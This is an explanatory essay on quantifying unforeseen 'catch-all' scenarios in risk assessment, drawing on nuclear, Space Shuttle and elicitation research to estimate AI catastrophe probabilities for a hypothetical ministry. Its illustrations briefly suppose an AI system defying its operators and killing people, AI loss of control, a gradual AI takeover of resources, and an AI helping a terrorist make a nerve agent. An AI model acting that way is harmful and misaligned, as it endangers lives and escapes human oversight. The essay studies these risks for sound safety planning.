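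Their better answer was the "other" category, which they numbered N + 1 because it follows the N scenarios already named. They called this "a little bit more than a trick" because it replaces an emotional objection with a question about a probability. They also thought there was always some evidence about that probability, because no scenario in category N + 1 has happened yet. If one had, it would already be on the list. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given evidence, would show how much this should change the estimate.

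Kaplan and Garrick left the calculation to others, but it is short. Call the unknown yearly rate of such events λ. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a distribution showing how plausible each rate seemed before looking at the record. At a rate of λ, the chance of seeing no events in T years is e^(−λT), and Bayes' theorem multiplies the two:

p(λ, given no events) ∝ p(λ) × e^(−λT)

A period without events makes high rates much less plausible, because they would probably have produced one. An analyst with no other information can use the *Jeffreys prior*, which is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the event rate. It gives equivalent results whether the rate is expressed as events per year or years between events. After k events in T years, the mean estimate of the rate is (k + 0.5)/T, or 0.5/T if there were no events.

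By the end of 2024, the world's reactors had accumulated about 20,200 reactor-years of operation, according to the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA (2025). The mean estimate is therefore 0.5/20,200, or about 0.000025 unlisted accidents per reactor-year. The IAEA's database listed 417 reactors in July 2026, so at that rate the chance of such an accident somewhere in the world would be about 1% a year.

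People have used general-purpose AI widely for only about four years, since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. With T = 4, the mean estimate is 0.125 unlisted million-death events a year, with a 95% range of about 0.0001 to 0.63. Over the nine years left before the ministry's deadline, this gives a 45% chance of at least one such event. That figure comes almost entirely from the prior, because four years without one provide very little evidence about an event that might happen once in a century.

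Counting AI systems separately doesn't change the estimated annual rate. A thousand systems running for four years would provide 4,000 system-years and a rate of 0.000125 per system-year. But if a thousand systems are still running, the combined rate is again 0.125 a year.

### A count that can only be zero

A more basic problem with the calculation is that analysts move each surprise onto the list after it happens. Category N + 1 can therefore always look empty, however incomplete the original list was. For example, after a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in March 1975, the Reactor Safety Study's team added a rough analysis of fires.

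Kaplan and Garrick described this rule themselves but still treated the zero as evidence. If the rule guarantees a count of zero, the probability of a zero is 1 at every rate λ, not e^(−λT). Multiplying the prior by 1 leaves it unchanged, so the count gives no information about the rate.

The estimate can be far too low. Suppose the original list omitted 100 kinds of reactor accident, each with a chance of one in 100,000 per reactor-year. After 20,200 reactor-years, about 18 of them would have happened and joined the list. The other 82 would still be in category N + 1, with a combined rate of 0.00082 per reactor-year. That is 33 times the estimate of 0.000025, yet the count for the category would still be zero.

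The record puts a rough limit on how often any single missing accident could happen, since one that happened every 2,000 reactor-years would almost certainly have occurred by now. But the record can't show how many rarer ones remain, and many rare accidents can add up to a serious risk.

Analysts can freeze a list of scenarios at some date and count the later accidents that weren't on it. If they instead updated the list after each accident, the count would always be zero. The three best-known reactor accidents show how hard it is to decide whether an accident was on the list. Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 began with events inside the plant, which human error made worse, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. Fukushima in 2011 began with an earthquake and a tsunami.

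Three Mile Island might not count as a surprise. Garrick, in a 2014 history of the field, recounted that the NRC embraced the Reactor Safety Study again after recognising that the study had identified the accident's sequence of events, though for a different reactor and with a different end state. Chernobyl had a Soviet design that the study never examined, so it was either a surprise or outside the question. The answer changes the rate considerably:

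| Accidents counted as surprises | Mean rate per reactor-year | Compared with a count of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000025 | – |
| 1 | 0.000074 | 3 times |
| 2 | 0.000124 | 5 times |
| 3 | 0.000173 | 7 times |

A strict count would also leave out the reactor-years before 1975, which would raise every rate a little.

### Estimating new surprises from old ones

Counting past surprises shows how often the old list failed. The current list should fail less often, because it includes those surprises. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate what is still missing in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on codebreaking during the war. The *Good–Turing estimate* says that the chance that the next observation will be of a new type is about

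(number of types seen exactly once) / (total number of observations)

Suppose a register holds 200 AI incidents, and 12 types of incident appear in it only once. The estimate is 12/200 = 0.06.

Of the 200 incidents in the register, 12 are the only one of their type, so each of those would have been a new type if it had come last. If the next incident resembles those already in the register, it should have about a 6% chance of being a new type. The analyst can make this estimate without knowing how many types exist in total.

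The estimate is useful for a register of small incidents, but it can't supply the ministry's 0.005. The 6% is the chance that an incident, if one happens, is of a new type, and it doesn't measure how many people that incident might kill. Most entries in the register would be common, minor failures, such as a chatbot inventing a legal case. New types could make up 6% of incidents and cause 90% of future deaths, or none.

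Applying the formula to catastrophes alone doesn't work either, because there are too few. If the three reactor accidents were of three different types, the estimated probability that the next one will be of a new type would be 3/3, or certainty. For AI catastrophes on the ministry's scale, the estimate would be 0/0, which is undefined.

Changes in AI systems also undermine the assumption that the next incident will resemble the earlier ones. A register of chatbot errors would have contained few examples of what can go wrong once AI systems act on their own. The estimate also depends on how finely someone sorts the incidents. If splitting some broad types raised the number of types with a single incident from 12 to 30, the estimate would rise from 6% to 15%, even though the incidents were the same.

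### How much earlier studies missed

An analyst can look at how much of the risk comparable studies missed, instead of counting surprises. Lewis and colleagues considered it "conceptually impossible" for a fault tree or event tree to be complete in a mathematical sense. They thought analysts should aim to show that what they had left out was small, and they called an omission *significant* if it would at least double the overall risk.

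The reviewers, who reported six months before the accident at Three Mile Island, disagreed about whether the Reactor Safety Study met that standard. Some pointed out that several hundred reactor-years had produced no warning signs of a major accident sequence that the study had missed, with the possible exception of Browns Ferry. They concluded that unidentified sequences might raise the risk by a small multiple at most, not tenfold. This is better evidence than Kaplan and Garrick's zero, because unlisted near misses could have occurred and stayed in the count. Others had a "nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that the known and unknown sequences together were much rarer than experience alone could establish.

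In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018) wrote that incompleteness was still the main criticism of risk analysis after forty years. He blamed a lack of will more than a lack of imagination. Analysts know how to do fuller studies, he argued, but regulations don't require them and too many decision makers think compliance is enough. He wanted studies to cover recovery from accidents, several reactors failing at one site, blocked roads, failed communications, sabotage and terrorism. He traced one Fukushima reactor's loss of cooling to a failure to understand how its valves would behave under degraded conditions.

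Everything on Garrick's list already has a name, so more work could move it out of the catch-all. His account is encouraging about those items but offers little help with scenarios nobody has conceived. Settling for all the important scenarios rather than every scenario, as Kaplan did in 1997 and Garrick and Johnson did again in *Employing the Risk Sciences to Improve the Performance of Complex Engineered Systems* (2015), doesn't help either, because nobody can tell that a missing scenario is unimportant without first thinking of it.

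The Space Shuttle provides a rare measurement of the gap between analyzed and actual risk. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett started from a risk model that NASA had built after both fatal Shuttle accidents. Others had used this model to work out the actual risk of each earlier flight. Benjamin and colleagues removed what NASA had learned from the accidents to calculate the risk that a detailed analysis would have found at the time. The actual risk was about five times that figure before the 25th flight, on which Challenger broke apart, and about three times before the 87th.

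An analyst shouldn't apply those multiples directly to a catch-all. Engineers already knew that cold could make seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets fail and that falling foam could damage the spacecraft, but they had badly underestimated both dangers. The factor of five therefore corrects for underestimated probabilities of named scenarios as well as for missing scenarios.

The Space Shuttle's technology was fairly mature, and Benjamin and colleagues suggest that testing had exposed most of the true unknowns. Newer systems tend to fail more often. For 19 families of rockets that entered service between 1957 and 1999, about 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with 7% of launches over the long run. Since AI developers release new systems every few months, the early launches may be the better comparison for AI.

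### Weighing evidence against something undefined

Even a good starting probability for the catch-all is hard to update. Philosophers met this problem when applying Bayes' theorem to scientific theories. To revise a theory's probability, a scientist needs its *likelihood*, which is how probable the evidence would be if the theory were true. "Some theory nobody has proposed is true" doesn't predict anything definite, so its likelihood is undefined. Abner Shimony discussed this difficulty in 1970, and Wesley Salmon later argued that nobody could work out the likelihood without predicting the future course of science.

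The same gap appears in the ministry's example. Suppose that in 2028 an AI system defies its operators and causes 200 deaths. The analyst estimates how likely such an incident would be in futures that lead to each named outcome, but can't do so for the catch-all. The last two columns show the updated probabilities if the missing likelihood is 0 and if it is 1. All the figures are illustrative.

| Category | Probability before | Chance of the incident | After, if the unknown is 0 | After, if the unknown is 1 |
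|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such event | 0.950 | 0.05 | 0.848 | 0.720 |
| Deliberate use | 0.020 | 0.10 | 0.036 | 0.030 |
| Loss of control | 0.015 | 0.40 | 0.107 | 0.091 |
| Malfunction | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Catch-all | 0.010 | Unknown | 0.000 | 0.152 |

Depending on that one missing number, the chance of a million-death event after the incident is anywhere from 15% to 28%.

One reply is to reserve a fixed probability for the catch-all and reduce it only when someone names a new scenario. If the analyst holds the catch-all at 0.010, the total comes to 16%. This is simple, but it assumes the incident is just as likely in catch-all futures as in the others taken together. An incident that surprised every expert should make further surprises seem more likely.

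Salmon preferred to compare only the named hypotheses. Before the incident, loss of control was three-quarters as likely as deliberate use. Afterwards it is three times as likely, whatever the unknown number is, because the catch-all cancels out of the ratio. The ratio is enough to decide how to divide money between those two dangers, but it doesn't show how large the total danger is, which the ministry's officials might want to know before setting the budget.

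When the total matters, the most honest answer is a range, and recording the catch-all's parts separately narrows it. Half of the 0.010 belongs to named items and mixtures, for which the incident's likelihood can be estimated. Only the 0.005 for unconceived events has an unknown likelihood. If the incident has a 5% chance under the named items and mixtures, the total runs from 16% to 22%.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford added a historical reason not to make that reserve too small. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted their evidence just as well and were accepted by later scientists. Darwin, for example, thought that parts of a parent's body gave off particles that formed the same parts in the child. He did not seriously consider that parent and child might be alike because both developed from the same inherited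 material.

Stanford's cases are good evidence that able people can overlook whole classes of explanation. The problem is probably smaller for a scenario set with broad headings, because a forecaster can put an event under the right heading without understanding how it will happen. There is also no way to derive a probability such as 0.005 from these historical failures.

### A range for the ministry's catch-all

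The catch-all's size depends on how much of the danger the named categories cover, so an analyst can estimate the total danger separately and subtract. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, do this by adding "unknown causes" to a fault tree through an OR gate. If P_T is the total probability of failure and P_K the probability from known causes, and the two kinds of cause are independent, the probability from unknown causes is

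P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

If the total probability is 0.3 and the probability of known causes is 0.1, P_U is (0.3 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.22. Everett and Dezfuli get 0.23 when they also allow for uncertainty about both inputs. The division is necessary because known and unknown causes can occur together. The ministry's categories are mutually exclusive, so subtraction is enough and gives 0.050 − 0.040 = 0.010.

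The method depends on a good estimate of the total. For rockets, Everett and Dezfuli can point out that even the most reliable have failed about once in 200 launches, so a new design is unlikely to do better than one in 500. The ministry has no comparable record, and if its analyst got the 0.050 by adding up the list, subtracting would only return the placeholder. The estimate has to come from people who judge the total before they see the categories, especially since people tend to neglect anything labelled "other".

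Until then, the analyst can calculate the catch-all's probability for different levels of coverage. The probabilities of the named categories add up to 0.040, so if these categories cover a share c of the total, the catch-all's probability is 0.040 × (1 − c)/c.

| Assumption | Coverage | Catch-all | Chance of a million-death event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unconceived remains | 89% | 0.005 | 0.045 |
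| The analyst's placeholder | 80% | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| Omissions double the risk, the reviewers' threshold for "significant" | 50% | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| As incomplete as the Shuttle analysis before flight 87 | 33% | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| As incomplete as the Shuttle analysis before flight 25 | 20% | 0.160 | 0.200 |

The catch-all can't be lower than 0.005, because the minor items and mixtures already account for that much. The analyst keeps 0.010 as the working figure, with a range of 0.005 to 0.040. The analyst leaves the Shuttle rows in the table as a warning but excludes them from the range, because part of those multiples comes from named dangers that engineers underestimated. The upper end is a judgement, and someone who gives more weight to AI's novelty could reasonably set it at 0.080.

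Whether the range is narrow enough depends on what the ministry will do with it. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2019), in *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis*, propose calling a scenario set comprehensive if the remaining uncertainty is too small to change the verdict on safety. In their example, the chance that a nuclear waste repository breaks a safety limit is initially between 0.03% and 99%. Computer simulations narrow the range to between 3.3% and 86%, which is still too wide to settle whether the repository is safe.

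Suppose the ministry would ask for emergency powers if the chance of a million-death event were above 10%. The analyst's range for the total, 4.5% to 8%, is entirely below that threshold, so more work on the catch-all would not change the decision. It could change the decision if the threshold were 6%. If officials prefer 0.080 as the upper end for the catch-all, the total could reach 12%, and even the 10% threshold would fall inside the range.

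## Asking experts for probabilities without the layout of the list distorting them

The ministry's analyst needs an estimate of the total danger that doesn't come from adding up the list, and so has to ask experts. Their answers will depend partly on how the questions are laid out. People tend to neglect whatever a list omits, and they often give an item more probability when it is split into parts. Most of the evidence for this comes from experiments on everyday subjects such as cars, pets and the weather.

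### Why the car won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a fault tree of the reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Some people saw a pruned tree, with three of the named branches missing. Each person read that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility, then divided 100 starting failures among the branches on the page (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*).

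Anyone who noticed the gap should have moved the missing branches' share to "all other problems". The table shows the average answers, rounded to whole percentages:

| Branch | Students, full tree | Students, pruned tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | 41% | 48% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | 10% | 23% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
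| Starting system | 20% | – | 11% | – |
| Ignition system | 14% | – | 25% | – |
| Mischief | 5% | – | 3% | – |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 6% | 22% |
| *What "other" should have been* | – | *47%* | – | *44%* |

The students should have moved 39 percentage points to "other" but moved only six, and gave the rest to the branches they could still see. Another group, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, gave "other" 23% instead of 61%.

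The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. They moved their estimates by about 16 points when they should have moved them by 38, which was still better than the students did. *Facts vs. Fears* calls them almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, but the comparison is rough because the two groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully. Experts on AI catastrophes may do worse than the mechanics, who had seen hundreds of cars that wouldn't start.

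In a second experiment, people who saw a pruned tree judged starting failures overall to be less likely. When Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch into two, people gave the two together more weight than the single branch.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three explanations for why people assign too little probability to "other". The first was availability, meaning that people judge causes by how easily they come to mind, and a missing branch doesn't remind them of its causes. The second was ambiguity, meaning that someone who thinks of a missing cause may file it under a branch that is still there. The third was credibility, meaning that people might reasonably assume the tree includes everything important. Availability was the main source of error. Ambiguity added to the error when the headings were unclear, and credibility explained none of it.

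An analyst can reduce the effect of availability. In 1988, Dubé-Rioux and Russo found the same neglect among managers, and it shrank when the managers first listed further causes themselves. A warning that the list is incomplete seems to help much less, since everyone in the car experiment had read one.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account of such errors. They proposed that people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has a degree of support s(A), the strength of the evidence that a person perceives for it. The judged probability that A is true, rather than an alternative B, is

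P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Unpacking a description tends to raise its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes those possibilities more vivid. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, give the example of "Joe will fly to Miami this year". The support should grow if the description becomes "Joe will fly to Miami this year for business or for pleasure", and grow again if people judge the two trips separately and someone adds up the results:

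s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

The theory predicts trouble for an analyst who asks about categories one at a time. Suppose the ministry's analyst asks how likely it is that a million-death event would be deliberate use rather than anything else, and then repeats the question for each of the other categories. The evidence supports the four in the proportions 4 : 3 : 1 : 2. But "anything else" lumps three categories together, and suppose that it gets only half of their combined support:

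| Category | Its own support | Support for "anything else" | Judged probability | Probability without the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate use | 4 | 3.0 | 57.1% | 40% |
| Loss of control | 3 | 3.5 | 46.2% | 30% |
| Malfunction | 1 | 4.5 | 18.2% | 10% |
| Catch-all | 2 | 4.0 | 33.3% | 20% |
| Total | | | 154.8% | 100% |

The probabilities under the headings in Saeri and colleagues' expert survey could add up to more than 100% because several catastrophes could happen together. These four categories can't overlap, so a total above 100% is an error here. Dividing every number by 1.548 would bring the total to 100% but wouldn't correct the proportions, since deliberate use would end up at 36.9% and malfunction at 11.7%.

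According to Brenner and Koehler, many studies have found such totals above 100%, among experts as well as other people. With only two specific possibilities, the judgments usually add up to about 100%, so the excess seems to come from lumping several possibilities together. In one study, people read about a murder with five suspects and judged each suspect's guilt separately. The total was further above 100% when the description contained more evidence against every suspect. An AI analyst can expect a similar effect. If a year's news makes every threat look more plausible, separate estimates may all rise, even if the relative strength of the evidence hasn't changed.

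Unpacking doesn't always raise a judgment, though. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, gave 162 students short descriptions of people and situations. One was about Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that she hated some types of pets, others that she hated "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and others that she hated "horses or some other types of pets". All three questions cover the same possibilities.

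Across the descriptions, the average judgment was 56.2% with no example, 57.3% with a typical example like tarantulas, and 44.6% with an unlikely one like horses. In earlier work, Hadjichristidis and others found that people judged death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" to be less likely than death from a natural cause. They suggest that people normally picture the typical members of a category, and that an odd example lowers the average. The original form of support theory doesn't allow this.

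The experiment used only eight descriptions, one of which the researchers excluded, but the drop of about 12 points is large enough to worry about. Experts who are given one bizarre story to explain "loss of control" may assign the whole category a lower probability than if they had seen no story. It would be safer to give them a definition with either several ordinary examples or no examples.

### The pull towards equal shares

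The number of items also affects the probabilities people give. A person asked whether Sunday will be the hottest day of next week may think of two possibilities, yes and no, and start from a probability of 1/2. If asked *which* day will be the hottest, the same person may think of seven possibilities and start from 1/7 for Sunday.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, call this *partition dependence*. They found that people's probabilities lean towards an equal share for every item on the list, or 1/n for n items. Fox and Clemen suspect that people begin with equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judgment as a weighted mixture of the two. In simplified form, if p is the probability that a person's evidence supports and w is the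 weight of the equal share, then

judged probability = (1 − w) × p + w × (1/n)

The layout of the list distorts estimates of rare events the most. Suppose the experts' evidence supports a 5% chance of a million-death event, and the pull toward equal probabilities for every item is weak, with w = 0.05. On a list with two items, "such an event" and "no such event", the experts would say 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 7.3%. If the analyst divides the event into the ministry's four categories, it takes up four of the five items, and its total rises to about 8.8% without any new evidence. If the analyst instead lists all 12 combinations of category and means of death, the event takes up 12 of 13 items, and its total rises to about 9.4%.

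The weight probably varies between groups and questions. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a 2003 experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, supported partition dependence, but the effect was more nuanced and depended more on context than expected. The formula is therefore better for checking a set of answers than for predicting them.

Asking for a range instead of a single number doesn't remove the distortion. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which the lower and upper probabilities people gave also depended on the partition. Ranges also tend to be too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that when people set limits that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the value falls outside them 20% to 50% of the time.

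### Fifteen ways for AI to turn out well

Eliezer Yudkowsky supplied a list on which to try these ideas. Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* is a market on a site where people bet play money, and it asks what the reason will be if AGI turns out well. To count as "okay", an outcome must achieve at least 20% of the greatest value that was attainable, and people alive today must not die or suffer some other awful fate. Yudkowsky wrote 15 stories about how this might happen, lettered A to O. Some time after July 2025, when 593 traders had taken part, these answers led:

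| Answer | Price |
|---|---|
| J. Something simple works, such as training an AI system on human data and rewarding it for being kind | 19% |
| I. Progress is gradual enough that people can learn to handle each danger in time | 18% |
| Something wonderful happens that no listed answer describes well | 16% |
| C. Making AI safe is easier than Yudkowsky predicts, and the leading developers manage it in time | 9% |
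| M. AI systems successfully do the safety research themselves | 9% |

None of the other answers was above 6%.

The third answer is a catch-all, with a note that its meaning may change if someone adds other options. If a new scenario were added after someone bought the catch-all at 16%, their bet would cover fewer futures. Comparing the catch-all's price on two dates therefore requires checking that the list was the same on both.

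Yudkowsky also warned traders about the list itself, writing that unpacking one outcome into many subcategories makes people give it more probability than a rival outcome that nobody has unpacked. His list unpacks "okay" into 15 stories and includes no bad endings. In an earlier set of prices on Manifold, traders gave 3% to a joke answer saying, in effect, that reality is impressed by such lists and allocates more probability to them.

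Traders in the market bet only on *why* things went well, so its prices can't directly exaggerate the chance that they will. But a reader who sees 15 routes to safety might still overestimate that chance. The layout could also affect which story looks most likely. J, C and M all describe making AI safe without a great breakthrough or a worldwide effort, and together they have 37%. If traders started by giving every answer an equal share, these three would start with three shares, while a single broader answer covering them would start with one.

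One trader on Manifold judged the prices against equal shares, asking why so many fairly plausible answers were below 0.5% when one would expect almost all of them to be within a factor of ten of "~6%". The list had 15 stories, a catch-all and a joke, so an equal share was 1/17, or about 6%. Someone who knew nothing about the answers would give each one that probability, and would have given each one less if Yudkowsky had written 30 stories. Traders moved a long way from equal shares, with actual prices ranging from 19% down to about 1%.

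Even so, the prices are weak evidence about AI. Story I, about gradual progress, was at 8% on Manifold when the market had 559 traders and at 18% when it had 593. One trader reported buying story E, in which an unaligned AI system happens to want a cheerful universe, up from 1% to 8%. In a second Manifold version of the question, users wrote the answers. The top two were "We create a truth economy" at 15% and "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz" at 14%, where Krantz is one of the traders. Neither resembles the leading answers on Yudkowsky's list.

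Other people have divided the bad outcome into specific causes. In one market described in Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, traders bet on how AI will kill everyone if it does, and the leading answer was a gradual takeover of resources, ahead of an engineered pandemic. A comment on Kendiukhov's post points out that many such markets are effectively polls weighted by play money, because a trader who bets correctly on extinction can't collect.

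### Long chains of steps

Yudkowsky describes the reverse of the unpacking problem, which he calls the Multiple Stage Fallacy. If you break any outcome into a long list of supposedly necessary steps, ask people for the probability of each, and multiply their answers, the outcome will look very improbable. People have raised this objection against Carlsmith's six-step argument about power-seeking AI.

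Partition dependence could be one cause of this, since each step is a yes-or-no question, which pulls the answer towards 1/2. Suppose an outcome needs ten steps, each with a probability of 95% given the ones before it, so that the outcome's probability is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If people give the equal share a weight of 0.2, they will put each step at 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%, and the product falls to about 22%.

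The same pull can also make a chain's estimate too high. If an outcome needs three steps with a probability of 20% each, its true probability is 0.8%. With the same weight, people would put each step at 26%, and the product would be 1.8%, more than double. The bias is downwards when most of the steps are likely, when people forget that the earlier steps have already happened, or when the outcome could also come about without some of the "necessary" steps, but not merely because the chain is long.

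The reply to Yudkowsky is that decomposition also exposes errors. A person who says only "5%" gives critics no steps to check. Because Carlsmith published his steps, readers could replace a number that looked wrong or point to catastrophes that his steps left out. Barrett and Baum found, while building their fault tree, that they didn't know whether developers need one safety measure or all four, which they probably wouldn't have noticed if they had made a single overall guess.

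Both sides have a point, and an analyst can use each method to check the other. If multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives 2% but the same experts directly estimate 20%, at least one of those numbers is wrong. The analyst can ask the experts which step they would change to reach 20%. If they wouldn't change any, the analyst can ask what route to the outcome the chain has left out.

### A procedure for the ministry

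The ministry's analyst recruits 20 specialists in epidemics, infrastructure, security and AI. AI models could answer too. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions. All the answers below are illustrative.

Before seeing any categories, each expert estimates the total probability by writing down in how many of 1,000 futures the ministry's million-death event happens. The analyst gives the experts a record of past events, from any cause, that killed a million people within a year, so that they have a better starting point than a probability of one half. The median answer is 45 in 1,000.

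Experts all have to answer in the same form, because a change of wording can matter more than a change of list. *Facts vs. Fears* summarises a study in which people asked how many die for every 100,000 who have a heart attack gave an average of about 13,000. When the question was how many survive for each person who dies, the answers were equivalent to 131 deaths per 100,000. The actual figure was 16,250. Asking experts to count futures also seems better than asking them for probabilities, since Tversky and Koehler found that the excess totals are smaller when people judge frequencies.

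Each half of the group then gets a different partition of the same events. Ten experts see the ministry's four categories. The other ten see a list that splits deliberate use into three items (by a state, by an organised group, by one person) and puts every other AI-related cause in a single item.

Before giving any numbers, each expert spends ten minutes writing down causes that fit none of the named items on their list. The experts then divide 100 events that each cause a million deaths among the items, and split the last item, "other", into causes somebody in the group could name and causes nobody has thought of. Listing the unnamed causes first follows from the 1988 result with managers, and it also gives the analyst material for a longer list.

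**The analyst compares the two halves:**

| | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate use | 37% | 47% (16% + 21% + 10%) |
| Loss of control | 29% | – |
| Malfunction | 11% | – |
| Everything else on the list | 23% | 53% |

Deliberate use gains ten points when it takes up three items instead of one. An equal share for it would be 25% on the first list and 75% on the second. If the pull towards equal shares explains the whole gap, then

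w = (0.47 − 0.37) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.2

and the probability that the experts' evidence supports is (0.37 − 0.2 × 0.25) / 0.8 = 0.40, or 40%. The same correction gives 30% for loss of control, 7.5% for malfunction and 22.5% for the catch-all.

The correction is rough because the formula can't separate people's tendency to give each option an equal share from other causes of the gap. Some of the gap may exist because the second list groups loss of control and malfunction under "every other cause", where people tend to neglect them. The two halves also contain different people, who may disagree. A plain average of the two answers for deliberate use would be 42%, so the choice of method matters less here than asking with two lists.

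**Finally, the experts reconcile their answers.** The analyst asks for the total again, and the median has risen from 45 futures to 55. In discussion, one expert says she had never considered an attack on water supplies until she wrote her own list, which is a good reason to keep a higher number. Two others realise that they have counted the same futures twice, once as terrorism and once as loss of control, so they lower their totals, and the median settles at 50.

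| Category | Corrected share | Futures out of 1,000 | Analyst's starting figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate use | 40% | 20 | 20 |
| Loss of control | 30% | 15 | 15 |
| Malfunction | 7.5% | 4 | 5 |
| Catch-all | 22.5% | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 100% | 50 | 50 |

No category has moved by more than about one future in 1,000, so the analyst keeps the starting figures. The analyst now has two estimates for the catch-all. Subtracting the analyst's 40 futures for the named categories from the experts' total of 50 leaves 10, and asking about the catch-all directly gave 11.

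The experts' individual totals still range from 5 futures to 200, a spread much larger than any of these layout effects. Four of the 20 experts put the chance of a million-death event above 10%, the level at which the ministry would ask for emergency powers. The analyst reports this alongside the median and includes the four experts' reasons.

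## Adding scenarios that nobody had thought of

The ministry's experts spent only ten minutes listing causes before giving any numbers, and one of them still found a danger she had never considered. A longer search should find more. The analyst has set aside 0.005 of the catch-all's 0.010 for events nobody has conceived, and must decide for each discovery whether its probability should come out of that reserve or from somewhere else.

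### One team writes the disaster, another prices it

American insurers already estimate the cost of disasters that have never happened. After the attacks of September 2001, they lacked the data to price terrorism reliably, and many raised their premiums steeply or stopped covering it, according to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). Congress created a federal backstop for terrorism insurance in 2002. Insurers now report to the U.S. Treasury each year. Every year's questions have included a new imaginary attack, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), and the Treasury publishes projections based on the answers.

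In the 2024 exercise, a car bomb scattered radioactive caesium over downtown Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The scenario specified the street corner, the wind and the neighbourhoods the dust would reach. Insurers had to estimate the damage to property, the business their customers would lose and the medical costs of workers in the area, but not how likely the attack was.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a similar exercise for AI that also asks for probabilities. They divide catastrophic events into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. The aim is to imagine events before they happen. Each round has four steps:

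1. An agency writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe, setting out who does what and in what order.
2. Underwriters, the specialists who price insurance, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story, and starts on a new story.

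In one sample story, a terrorist gets an AI system's help to make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Readers can also use the story to identify possible safeguards, because it includes points where someone could have stopped the attack, such as when the terrorist asks the AI system for help.

The detail helps the underwriters estimate the damage. But a story this detailed has almost no chance of coming true exactly as written, so they have to estimate the probability of a class of events, such as radioactive bombs in American city centres. The agency should define that class before asking for estimates.

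### What the loss model shows

Carpenter and colleagues borrow a standard model from insurance. Catastrophes of each kind arrive at random, at a constant average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The expected yearly loss is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event. With invented numbers:

| Source of loss | Events per year | Average loss | Expected yearly loss |
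|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents people have observed | 1 | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Three imagined catastrophes, each once a century | 0.03 | $100 billion | $3 billion |
| Total | | | $5 billion |

An analyst who skips the exercise might still think of some of the imagined risk. If that share is π, the analyst's estimate is too low by

(1 − π) × (events per year) × (average loss)

If π is one third, the shortfall is ⅔ × 0.03 × $100 billion = $2 billion. This analyst also underestimates how much losses vary from year to year, because the missing events are rare and enormous.

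The result is less impressive than it looks because Carpenter and colleagues measure the shortfall against the underwriters' own total, not the true risk. They mainly show that leaving positive numbers out of a sum makes it smaller. They allow for errors in the underwriters' damage estimates but assume that these average out to zero. If underwriters consistently overestimate the damage from AI disasters, and have no insurance claims to correct them, each new scenario could make the total less accurate.

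The model is more useful for deciding how long to keep searching. The gains are largest in the early rounds, especially if people would otherwise be slow to imagine these risks. The agency should continue as long as it expects the next round to be worth more than it costs. In the model, more detailed stories make the damage estimates more precise without raising or lowering them on average.

Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to stop fear from inflating the estimates. Someone who has spent weeks writing about catastrophe may come to find it likely. Carpenter and colleagues worry about a "red line event", with an expected loss so large that a regulator would ban or delay AI. Independent underwriters can read such a scenario sceptically and give it a probability close to zero. This works only if they are calmer than the writers. If they are just as anxious, the total will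 include their exaggerated estimates, which do the most harm in the early rounds, when there are few others to dilute them.

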